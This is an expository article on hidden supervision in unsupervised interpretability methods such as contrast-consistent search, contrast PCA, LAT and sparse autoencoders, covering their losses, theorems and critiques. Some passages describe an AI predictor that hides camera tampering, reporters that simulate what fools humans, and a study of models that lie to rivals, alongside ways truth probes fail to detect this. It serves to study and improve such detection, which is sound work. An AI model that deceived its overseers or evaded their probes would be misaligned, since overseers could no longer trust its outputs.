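# Hidden supervision in unsupervised interpretability methods

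## What an unsupervised method is supposed to show

Hidden supervision is the use of correct answers, or of the answers a researcher expects, outside the fitting step of a method described as unsupervised. An unsupervised method learns from data without an answer key. Researchers claim that several such methods can read what a language model represents, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The fitting step uses no answers, but people also choose the texts, the part of the model to examine, the settings, and a name for whatever the method finds, and answers can influence any of those choices. How much this matters depends on what the researcher claims about the result.

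### Activations, directions and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

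A direction in that space is also a vector. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products to get a single number, a score. Much of the field assumes that some concepts correspond to directions, so that the score roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis. They treat it as an approximation, since linear methods succeed on many concepts but researchers have also found representations that are nonlinear or that spread over several interacting subspaces.

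A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier at every layer of a network to predict the correct label. To build a probe for a language model, a researcher might collect a few thousand sentences, have people mark each one true or false, record the activation of each sentence's last token, and adjust a direction until true sentences score high and false ones low. The marks are labels, a term used from here on for any judgement by a person or a machine of the right answer or concept for an example, however the researcher uses it.

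A probe that scores well on new sentences shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses this distinction and describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was irrelevant to the task the model had learned. A flexible enough probe may also learn the probing task itself. One check is to fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and see how much worse it does. Linear probes tend to do better on this check than nonlinear ones, which is one reason they are popular.

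Unsupervised methods need a fitting objective that doesn't use labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question and fits a probe to give the two texts opposite, confident scores. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) prompts the model about a concept and takes the direction along which the resulting activations differ most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them.

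### Why anyone would do without labels

The most ambitious reason comes from AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but the footage shows no sign of it. They would therefore like to train another component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

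People can supply training answers for easy cases, where they can see what happened, but two very different reporters fit those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two differ only where people are fooled, which are the cases that matter. Labels for those cases would tell the reporters apart, but nobody can produce them reliably. If the training answers contain human errors, a reporter that copies the errors fits the answers better than an honest one. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, proposes a training scheme meant to draw out a model's latent knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would say.

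In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that a model that learns to imitate people may repeat their errors, and that a model that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. They introduced CCS to find knowledge in the activations instead, in a "purely unsupervised" way. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%.

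They also put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like the gap between outputs and knowledge that the vault story depends on, but a footnote weakens that reading by reporting that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. The model may therefore have done worse because the kind of prompt was unfamiliar, not because it contained false information.

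*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LAT, gives a related reason. It lists the "absence of annotation bias" as an advantage of unlabelled texts, and an important one for anyone who hopes to extract representations that exceed human understanding.

Fitting probes with labels also raises a worry that has nothing to do with superhuman systems. A labelled probe tests for the property its maker named, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that nobody can know in advance which properties a model represents. A study may probe successfully for parts of speech and miss whatever the model relies on. The probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the named property in the training texts. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth failed on simple negated sentences. *Probing and Steering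 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as a reason to judge probes mainly on texts unlike those they were fitted to.

Methods without labels can work well in practice. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that labels a dataset using a model's own predictions, working on outputs rather than activations. It rivals training on human labels for common misconceptions and for checking mathematics. The accompanying paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), adds a task on which models far outperform people, where weak human labels failed to bring out the models' full ability. In another of the paper's experiments, the experimenters invented a personal preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the algorithm to pick the better poem of each pair. It did no better than guessing, because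 a method without labels can only find what already stands out to the model, and nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun.

### Three claims in one sentence

"We found the model's representation of truth without supervision" is a short sentence that makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The no-labels claim is that the method reaches its accuracy without using labels at any step of the procedure. This would matter because researchers could then repeat the whole procedure on questions that nobody can answer.

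The prominence claim is that the structure the method finds stands out in the model and that the researcher did not put it there. Burns and colleagues describe truth as a "salient" feature, meaning that it shapes the activations strongly enough for a simple method to find it. As evidence, they report that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single pair of texts, and that an even simpler method, contrast PCA, reaches 70.1%. Contrast PCA subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the direction along which the differences vary most.

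The meaning claim is that the structure represents in the model what the researcher says it represents. Burns and colleagues ask in what sense CCS finds truth, and answer mainly with evidence of transfer. A probe fitted on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it can hardly have learned a quirk of product reviews. But this success does not settle what the direction represents, because people know the answers in all of those datasets.

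A method can use no labels even when what it finds depends on how someone chose the data. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and finds the dominant direction of the differences between their activations. Vicidomini proves that swapping which sentence in a pair counts as true does not change the line this direction lies on, so the fit uses no truth labels. But when some pairs also contained negated sentences, the dominant direction lined up almost perfectly with the difference between affirming and negating (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 is identical) and hardly at all with truth in general (0.157). The fit uses no labels in either case, but the prominence of truth in the first case depends a good deal on how someone wrote the pairs.

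Finding a prominent feature does not establish its meaning either. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to each of a set of film reviews saying that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. CCS and the other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The experimenters had made her opinion prominent on purpose, and with an instruction-tuned model they had to state it more insistently to get as clear an effect. The paper also explains that claims about meaning are so hard to check because datasets record what people think they know, and there are no labels for what the model knows.

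### What labels can do

Hidden supervision is any use of labels or of the expected answer outside the fitting step, in a method described as unsupervised. This includes expectations that nobody wrote down as labels, such as a researcher's sense of what a truth direction should look like. Authors often state these uses plainly in their methods sections, but the abstract then calls the method "unsupervised" without mentioning them, so "hidden" does not imply deliberate concealment.

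Researchers can use labels to fit, select, evaluate or interpret a result. In fitting, the training procedure adjusts a direction to agree with the labels. In selection, the researcher compares several candidates, such as layers, settings, prompts or whole sets of texts, and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels. In evaluation, the researcher measures a finished result against the labels and changes nothing afterwards. In interpretation, the researcher uses the labels to decide what the result stands for, including its name and which end of a direction means "true".

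Vicidomini divides the process similarly, with supervision in building the dataset, none in estimating the direction, and supervision again in orienting and scoring it. Orienting and scoring are better treated separately, because only orienting changes what the method outputs. This suggests a simple test, which is whether the direction, its orientation or its name would have been different if the labels had never existed. If the labels were used only for evaluation, the result would be the same, but people would not know how good it was.

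Suppose a researcher has ten yes/no questions about geography, with the answers, and a label-free method that has produced one direction at a layer she fixed beforehand. The direction gets eight of the ten right. A direction no better than a coin toss would get at least eight right about one time in eighteen, so she has modest evidence that hers is better than chance. Now suppose she instead runs the method at twenty layers, checks each direction against the same ten answers, and reports the best, which also gets eight right. If all twenty directions were no better than chance and independent of one another, at least one would get eight or more right about two times in three. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the figure would be lower in a real model.) The reported score is the same, but because she used the answers to choose the layer, it is now very little evidence that the direction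 is better than chance.

She can get a fair estimate of the winning layer's accuracy by testing it on fresh questions. But she still can't claim to have used no labels, because she used the answers to pick the layer, and she couldn't have done that with questions nobody can answer. She could use the layer she picked on the geography questions for the harder ones and hope that it suits them. That may well work. The designers of the vault take the same risk when they train a reporter on easy cases.

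A single study can use correct answers for both evaluation and selection. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) scores its methods against correct answers and notes that such answers would not exist for tasks beyond human ability. It also uses correct answers to choose the layer, on one mathematics dataset, and to orient the fully unsupervised probes. Unlike scoring, these two uses help determine the final probes. Someone who tries five methods and publishes only the one that scored well has also made a selection, even if each score came from a single run on untouched data.

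Interpretation raises a different problem. Suppose our geographer calls her direction a truth direction because true answers score high on it. If most people would answer all ten questions correctly, a direction that tracked popular belief would have had the same score and been given the same name. A question about whether Sydney is the capital of Australia might have distinguished the two. For dictionary methods, most of the labelling happens during interpretation. Davies and Khakzar observe that SAEs remove the need for labelled training data but shift annotation to the entries of the finished dictionary, which a person or another model must inspect and name for each new dictionary. Odaibo (2019), in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?*, argued more generally that clusters and principal components imply nothing about categories such as "cat" or "face" until somebody attaches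 those words to them. Odaibo would drop the term "unsupervised" altogether. That seems too much, since fitting without labels is a real difference between methods and the only reason the no-labels claim is worth testing.

Supervision is a problem only when a researcher draws a conclusion that assumes labels played no part when they did. For example, a researcher may conclude that a method will work where no answers exist, even though its layer was chosen using known answers. They may also conclude that a direction cannot reflect human opinion when it was named on the basis of human opinion. Anyone who wants to flag a known kind of malicious code, and has examples of it, should probably fit a probe with labels. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the labelled probe outperformed CCS by more than twelve percentage points.

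## What the training objectives settle and what they leave open

CCS, contrast PCA, LAT and SAEs each minimize or maximize a training objective that doesn't include labels. But many different results can meet an objective equally well, and something else then determines which one the researcher gets. Labels can influence that selection, so it helps to know how much each objective leaves open.

### How contrast-consistent search works

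CCS starts with yes/no questions. The researcher writes out each question with both answers to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other opposites work too, such as "positive" and "negative" for a review. The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records an activation from each, usually at the last token.

The two activations differ for at least two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each, then do the same for the "No" texts. This mean normalisation gives the two groups the same centre. It removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common, but if the word "Yes" affects the activations differently from one question to the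 next, some of its effect remains.

A probe then converts each normalised activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Call the probe's output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

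consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Exactly one of the two texts is true, so their probabilities of truth should add up to 1. The consistency loss is zero when the probe's two outputs add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would also have zero consistency loss, so the confidence loss penalises that solution. To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and reads a result above 0.5 as "Yes".

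Suppose a probe outputs 0.8 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 for "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.8 − (1 − 0.3))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The averaged prediction is (0.8 + (1 − 0.3))/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25. These calculations use only the probe's outputs, so they would be the same whether or not cats are mammals.

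Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. Selecting a run this way also requires no answers. The table gives their accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten datasets. "Calibrated direct answers" are the model's own answers after a correction that makes it choose each option half the time.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
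|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated direct answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Contrast PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Probe fitted with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

These results come from models released between 2019 and 2021. CCS's four-point lead over direct answers comes mostly from T5. Without T5, the lead would be just under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS was less accurate than direct answers. Rewording the prompt changed the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it changed the accuracy of direct answers. The means exclude a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. All the CCS and contrast PCA figures assume that someone has correctly identified which end of the direction means "true", a step discussed later.

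### Principal components, with and without contrast pairs

Contrast PCA uses the same normalised pairs but has no probabilities and no losses. Let dᵢ be the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation for question i. The method picks the direction v, of length 1, that maximises vᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix of these differences:

S = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The solution is the top eigenvector of S. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. For S, the eigenvalue equals the spread along that vector. Questions whose differences project to a positive number go into one group, and the rest go into the other.

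Suppose there are four questions, and their differences in two dimensions are (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, so the method picks the first axis and separates the first two questions from the last two. This grouping is perfect if the first axis tracks truth, but no better than chance if the second does, even though the activations contain the right answer to every question.

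Schouten and Bloem (2025) found something like this in a real model. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, they tested each of the top five components separately in Llama-2-7b. For statements that place a city in a country, they took activations at the full stop that ends the statement. The top component sorted true from false with 51% accuracy and the second with 97%. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 53% and 92%. For a set of numerical comparisons, the first three components were all close to chance and the fourth reached 94%. In each case, one component separated true from false accurately, but it was not the one the objective ranked first. At the token that contains the answer, the top component did well on all three datasets.

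Even when the top component is the right one, the objective doesn't determine its sign. If v maximises the spread, so does −v, and swapping them reverses every answer. The software returns one or the other for reasons unrelated to truth.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues raise the further difficulty that the direction of greatest variance depends partly on how the network scales its activations. If one stretched the activations along some direction and adjusted the next layer to undo the stretching, the model would behave exactly as before, but PCA could return a different direction. They also tried searching for directions along which the differences form two tight clusters, measured by a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. This search averaged 70.2%, practically the same as contrast PCA, so scaling doesn't seem to have mattered much in their experiments.

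LAT also ends with a principal component, but Zou and colleagues build its inputs differently for concepts, such as truthfulness, and for functions, their term for things a model does, such as honesty. For a concept, they insert each text into a template that asks about the concept and ends with words like "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They record the activation at the last token, pair the texts at random, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, normalise the differences, and take the top principal component.

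LAT for concepts takes differences between randomly paired activations, and the difference between two independent draws from the same collection has exactly twice the covariance of a single draw. Apart from the normalisation, the method is therefore ordinary PCA on the prompted activations, and nothing in the arithmetic is specific to truthfulness. If the result tracks truthfulness, it is because the texts vary in truthfulness and the template makes that variation large.

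To study a function such as honesty, Zou and colleagues run the same material under an experimental prompt and a reference prompt. For honesty, they tell a chat model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They record activations at every token of the response, subtract the reference activations from the experimental ones, and reverse the sign of every other difference. PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, which would remove any shift that all the differences share. Reversing half of the differences turns that shared shift into spread, which PCA can find.

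Zou and colleagues call this procedure "fully unsupervised" because the texts have no labels for honesty. The texts are indeed unlabeled, and the sign reversals discard the record of which prompt asked for honesty. But the researcher still constructs each pair from one honest-condition activation and one dishonest-condition activation, so the pairs contain much more information about the target than the random pairs do. In both versions, Zou and colleagues use labels to set the sign of the final direction.

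### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs no questions, pairs or special prompts. It trains on activations from ordinary text. Its dictionary has m entries, called latents, with directions d₁, …, dₘ of length 1, and m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in an activation. For an activation x, an encoder (a linear map whose negative outputs become zero) computes the activation of each latent, z₁, …, zₘ. The decoder then forms the reconstruction x̂ by adding up the dictionary directions in those amounts, plus a constant vector a:

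x̂ = a + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages using many latents at once. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents. Researchers hope that if a dictionary can describe each activation with few latents, its entries will correspond to meaningful features.

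The dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one with a separate latent for each concept. Suppose "French" and "legal text" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a token in a French contract has both with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each reconstructs this activation at a penalty of 2λ. A third latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it alone, with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. With room for a third latent, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has a "French legal text" latent, and its "French" latent is inactive on French contracts. Neither dictionary is wrong, and the width m determines which one the researcher gets. The objective cannot be used to set m, because an extra latent can stay unused and so never raises the lowest achievable loss. It cannot be used to set λ either, because the loss is lowest when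 λ is zero, which removes the pressure towards sparsity.

Shuffling the latents doesn't change the loss, so their order is also arbitrary, and training doesn't name them. Their sign is fixed, unlike that of principal components, because z cannot be negative. A concept with two poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, may therefore need two latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different concepts, so some of what a researcher finds in a dictionary may come from the random initialization.

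### What consistency does not pin down

The CCS loss looks more demanding than variance or sparsity because it encodes a logical property of truth. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a model would satisfy that property. But the loss doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. If 1 − p replaces every output p of a consistent probe, p⁺ and p⁻ trade places, so both terms of the loss stay the same while every answer is reversed.

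Farquhar and colleagues proved the much stronger result (Theorem 1) that for any rule h assigning 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe that reproduces h with the lowest possible loss. The rule could be the correct answer, whether the question contains the letter k, or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. Its consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore zero, and the averaged prediction is (h + (1 − (1 − h)))/2 = h. For the geographer's ten questions, all 1,024 possible answer patterns can be produced with zero loss, though only one is correct.

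A real probe's loss can only approach zero, because the sigmoid keeps its outputs strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that gives that pattern with exactly the same loss. This second probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on every question where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one.

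The proof of Theorem 2 requires a small correction to the loss. The outputs 0.8 and 0.3 from before have a loss of 0.10. Reversing them gives 0.2 and 0.7, and the loss falls to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. It falls because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so it favours pairs that add up to less than 1, regardless of which text is true. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the confidence loss, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.05.

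The uncorrected loss is still in use. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies it to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and harmless statements. The paper adds a "polar consistency" score, which checks whether a probe that accepts a statement also rejects its opposite. This is a sensible test of coherence, but like the loss, the score does not change when every p is replaced with 1 − p. The paper itself lists an internally consistent preference for the harmful statements as a possible outcome.

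Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems about CCS prove only that these probes exist. Training may never find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. A linear probe has only one direction and one constant to adjust, so it can't match an arbitrary pattern of answers over a large and varied set of questions.

That reassurance mostly disappears on small datasets. When activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually match any pattern of answers on those texts and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. (The exceptions are all "Yes" and all "No", which the normalisation rules out.) Testing on fresh questions is then essential, because a random pattern will not carry over to them. Good accuracy there shows that the probe has picked up something systematic, which could be truth but could also be something like Alice's opinion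 of the film reviews, which CCS found.

### Many probes that work

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined which probes CCS finds in practice in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. The main experiment trained CCS probes one at a time for twenty rounds, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When the probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy barely fell. On UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. A researcher could have presented any of at least twenty perpendicular directions as the model's representation of truth.

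Ten CCS runs from different starting points gave roughly similar directions, at least on the datasets where CCS was accurate. The training procedure therefore consistently leads to one region of the space, though the accuracy figures don't show why. The difference between the average activations of true and false statements gave a direction that held all the linearly readable information about truth. When Roger removed it, both CCS and labelled probes fell to chance. CCS did not find this direction, which requires labels to find.

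The loss was a poor guide to how well a probe worked. On questions outside the training set, it was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every text. The probes had overfitted, and they often called both halves of a pair true or both false. Accuracy stayed high because the averaged prediction is right whenever the more confident half is right. Since the probes often don't satisfy the logic of truth on new questions, it is hard to attribute their success to satisfying it.

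Roger also tested probes with random, untrained directions, which reached 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of that accuracy comes from the scoring rule, which reverses a probe's answers if fewer than half are right. A CCS co-author replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five, and that the team had never claimed to find a unique direction. The co-author also asked whether the twenty directions sort statements in roughly the same way, which would make them equivalent for getting answers.

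For questions like the ones Roger used, it seems to make no difference which of the twenty probes a researcher picks if they all give the same answers. But the claim that the method needs no labels matters most for questions that nobody can answer, and agreement on easy questions doesn't guarantee agreement on those. The direct translator and the human simulator also agree on every case that people can check. It is even harder to justify saying that a particular direction *is* the model's representation of truth, because many directions satisfy the objective and it provides no grounds for choosing among them.

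### Why CCS works as well as it does

In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, CCS relied more on its confidence loss than on its consistency loss, which is the one meant to capture the logic of truth. They retrained CCS with each loss removed in turn, on five datasets where the full method did well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss was meant only to exclude the probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. When they instead excluded that probe by fixing the length of θ and discarding the dimensions in which the training data did not vary, training on the consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 74%.

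They argue that a probe can be confident only if its scores are far from zero, which happens along directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore pushes θ towards the top principal components. On film reviews, training with this loss alone gave directions whose cosine with the first component averaged over 0.5. Because of the way people write contrast pairs, the feature that differs within a pair is often among those top components. This would explain why contrast PCA, which has no consistency term, comes within about a point of CCS in the 2022 results.

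Consistency alone fails because it is too easy to satisfy. Along a direction in which nothing varies much, every output is close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to nearly 1. Schouten and Bloem argue that a researcher really wants *relative* consistency, meaning that the scores of the two texts cancel out even though the scores themselves are large. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair onto a direction. One version of their method compares the spread of the sum s⁺ + s⁻ with the spread of the separate scores. Since

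(s⁺ + s⁻)² − (s⁺)² − (s⁻)² = 2s⁺s⁻,

the best direction is the one for which the products s⁺s⁻ add up to the most negative total. Finding it is an eigenvector problem with an exact solution, so no random starting point is involved. Where CCS gave the same accuracy on every run, this method matched it almost exactly. Where CCS varied from run to run, the new accuracy fell between its best and worst runs.

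The eigenvalues also help show whether a dataset isolates one feature. If it does, one eigenvalue should be far larger than the rest, as was the case for the Amazon reviews. COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect, produced two large eigenvalues. The top eigenvector predicted the correct answer 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this eigenvector tracked whether an answer was pleasant, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of thirty CCS runs.

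This is an advance on CCS because the eigenvalues can be used to detect a problem without any labels. But they could not show which of the two directions was about plausibility. Schouten and Bloem established that by reading examples and comparing the second direction with the correct answers. Someone using this method on questions without known answers would see the same two large eigenvalues, but would have only the examples for telling the directions apart.

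### An older impossibility result

Farquhar and colleagues say their theorems are analogous to a result about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of data. For pictures of an object, the factors might be its position, size and colour, and a disentangled representation would have one number for each. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

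Suppose two or more independent factors z generated the data, and their distribution has a probability density. By the theorem, there are infinitely many reversible functions f that turn z into new factors f(z) with exactly the same distribution. The new factors are completely entangled with the old ones, meaning that each new factor depends on every old one. Someone who sees only the data can't tell whether z or f(z) produced it, and a representation that separates one set of factors must mix up the other.

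The simplest example has two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and have the same distribution. If the original factors are size and brightness, the new ones are "large and bright" and "large but dim". Size and brightness cannot be identified as the real factors from any amount of data. This example works because the joint distribution of the two factors is rotationally symmetric, but the theorem also covers distributions without that symmetry, such as uniform ones.

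Locatello and colleagues think disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data has structure that a method with suitable inductive biases can exploit. An inductive bias is anything besides the data and the objective that makes a method favour some solutions over others, such as the form of the probe or the way the optimiser searches. They argue that the bias has to match the data and that researchers should say what it is.

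In both disentanglement and CCS, one can scramble the meaning of a solution without affecting what the method measures. But the disentanglement result applies to every method that uses only the data, while Theorems 1 and 2 apply to one particular loss, so a better loss might avoid this problem. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency conditions would be enough, because a model that predicts text written by many kinds of people probably represents what those people believe, and a coherent set of beliefs can pass the same consistency tests as knowledge.

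The disentanglement theorem also allows the data to depend on the factors in arbitrarily complicated ways. This matters because classical methods can recover independent, non-Gaussian factors when the observations are linear mixtures of them. No comparably general result exists for nonlinear mixtures. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, language models are closer to the case where the factors can be recovered.

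SAEs benefit from this most directly, since they assume that activations are linear sums of a few features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determines the features if each activation contains only a few of them and their directions are close to perpendicular. This holds even when there are more features than dimensions and their number is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves, under some conditions on the directions, that an SAE with enough latents can recover the true features if those features are so rare that two almost never occur together. This fits the French contract example, where the misleading third latent lowered the loss only because "French" and "legal text" occurred on the same token.

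The disentanglement theorem therefore doesn't prove that SAEs can't work. It's still unclear whether real activations are sparse enough, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a weaker requirement, that independent trainings should give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries. An SAE that fails this requirement can't be reliably recovering the true features, but an SAE could also meet it by learning the same wrong dictionary every time. Even a correct dictionary wouldn't include names for its features.

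### What fills the gap

An inductive bias or the researcher must settle whatever the training objective leaves open. For CCS, the bias includes the linear form of the probe, the optimiser, and the pull towards high-variance directions. The prompt and the language model also matter, because they determine which directions have high variance. Farquhar and colleagues remark that no solid argument ensures that any of these favours knowledge over other features. Biases can settle a great deal without anyone looking at an answer, and they may well explain most of the accuracy in the 2022 table. But they don't determine some things, such as which end of a principal component means "true", so the researcher has to decide them.

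What the training objectives settle isn't cleanly separate from what they leave open, because researchers also choose the biases. A researcher who selects a method by its accuracy has used the correct answers to choose a bias.

A small number of labels can make a difference. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled representations on seven datasets. Choosing a probe's sign takes only one bit of information, but that bit turns a probe that gets 5% of its answers right into one that gets 95% right. The probe needs that bit to be useful, but one bit cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the rest of the information must come from the activations. It therefore matters to count how many such choices a researcher made while able to see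 the answers.

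## Choosing the texts, the prompts and the label balance

Before fitting a method, a researcher has to choose the texts the language model will read. The method can only find features that vary across those texts, and it tends to find the ones that vary most. The choice of texts therefore strongly influences the result, even if the researcher never looks at the labels. In practice researchers usually do look at them, most often to make sure that half are "Yes".

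### What the texts allow a method to find

Even a probe fitted with labels can learn the wrong property because of the texts chosen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer allies truthfully and lie to rivals. In exchanges with allies, the model always gives the true answer, so the labels for "what is true" and "what the model will say" are identical. The paper measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A truth probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, which is almost perfectly backwards, because it had learned what the model would say. A probe fitted on the same layer with both kinds of exchange scored 1.000. In some other runs, the probe fitted on allies carried over fairly well (0.815 and 0.969), so texts like these can produce a bad probe but don't always.

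Researchers use contrast pairs to control what varies. The two halves share their topic, style and length, so they differ in little except the last word and whatever depends on it, including truth. Schouten and Bloem note that the probe gets no labels but exploits pairs "which we know to have opposite feature values". They add that truth isn't the only feature one would expect to be consistent in this way. The two answers to the question about Sydney also differ in whether a typical person would agree with them, and nothing in the pair shows which difference the researcher wants.

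Burns and colleagues compare contrast PCA to a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which used the differences within pairs such as "she" and "he" to look for a gender direction in word vectors. Anyone who writes such a pair knows which word is female, so every pair comes with a label. With a "Yes" and "No" pair, the researcher knows that one half is true but needn't know which. Burns and colleagues rightly stress this difference. By writing the "Yes" and "No" pairs, the researcher specifies what kind of thing the method should look for without supplying any of the answers.

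LAT is more direct, because Zou and colleagues name the concept in the template itself, with a word such as "truthfulness" or "happiness". They found that showing the model vivid examples without asking about the concept didn't reliably produce a strong response. They also report that PCA can work better when the two texts in each pair differ only in the target concept. Making such pairs again requires somebody to have the concept in mind.

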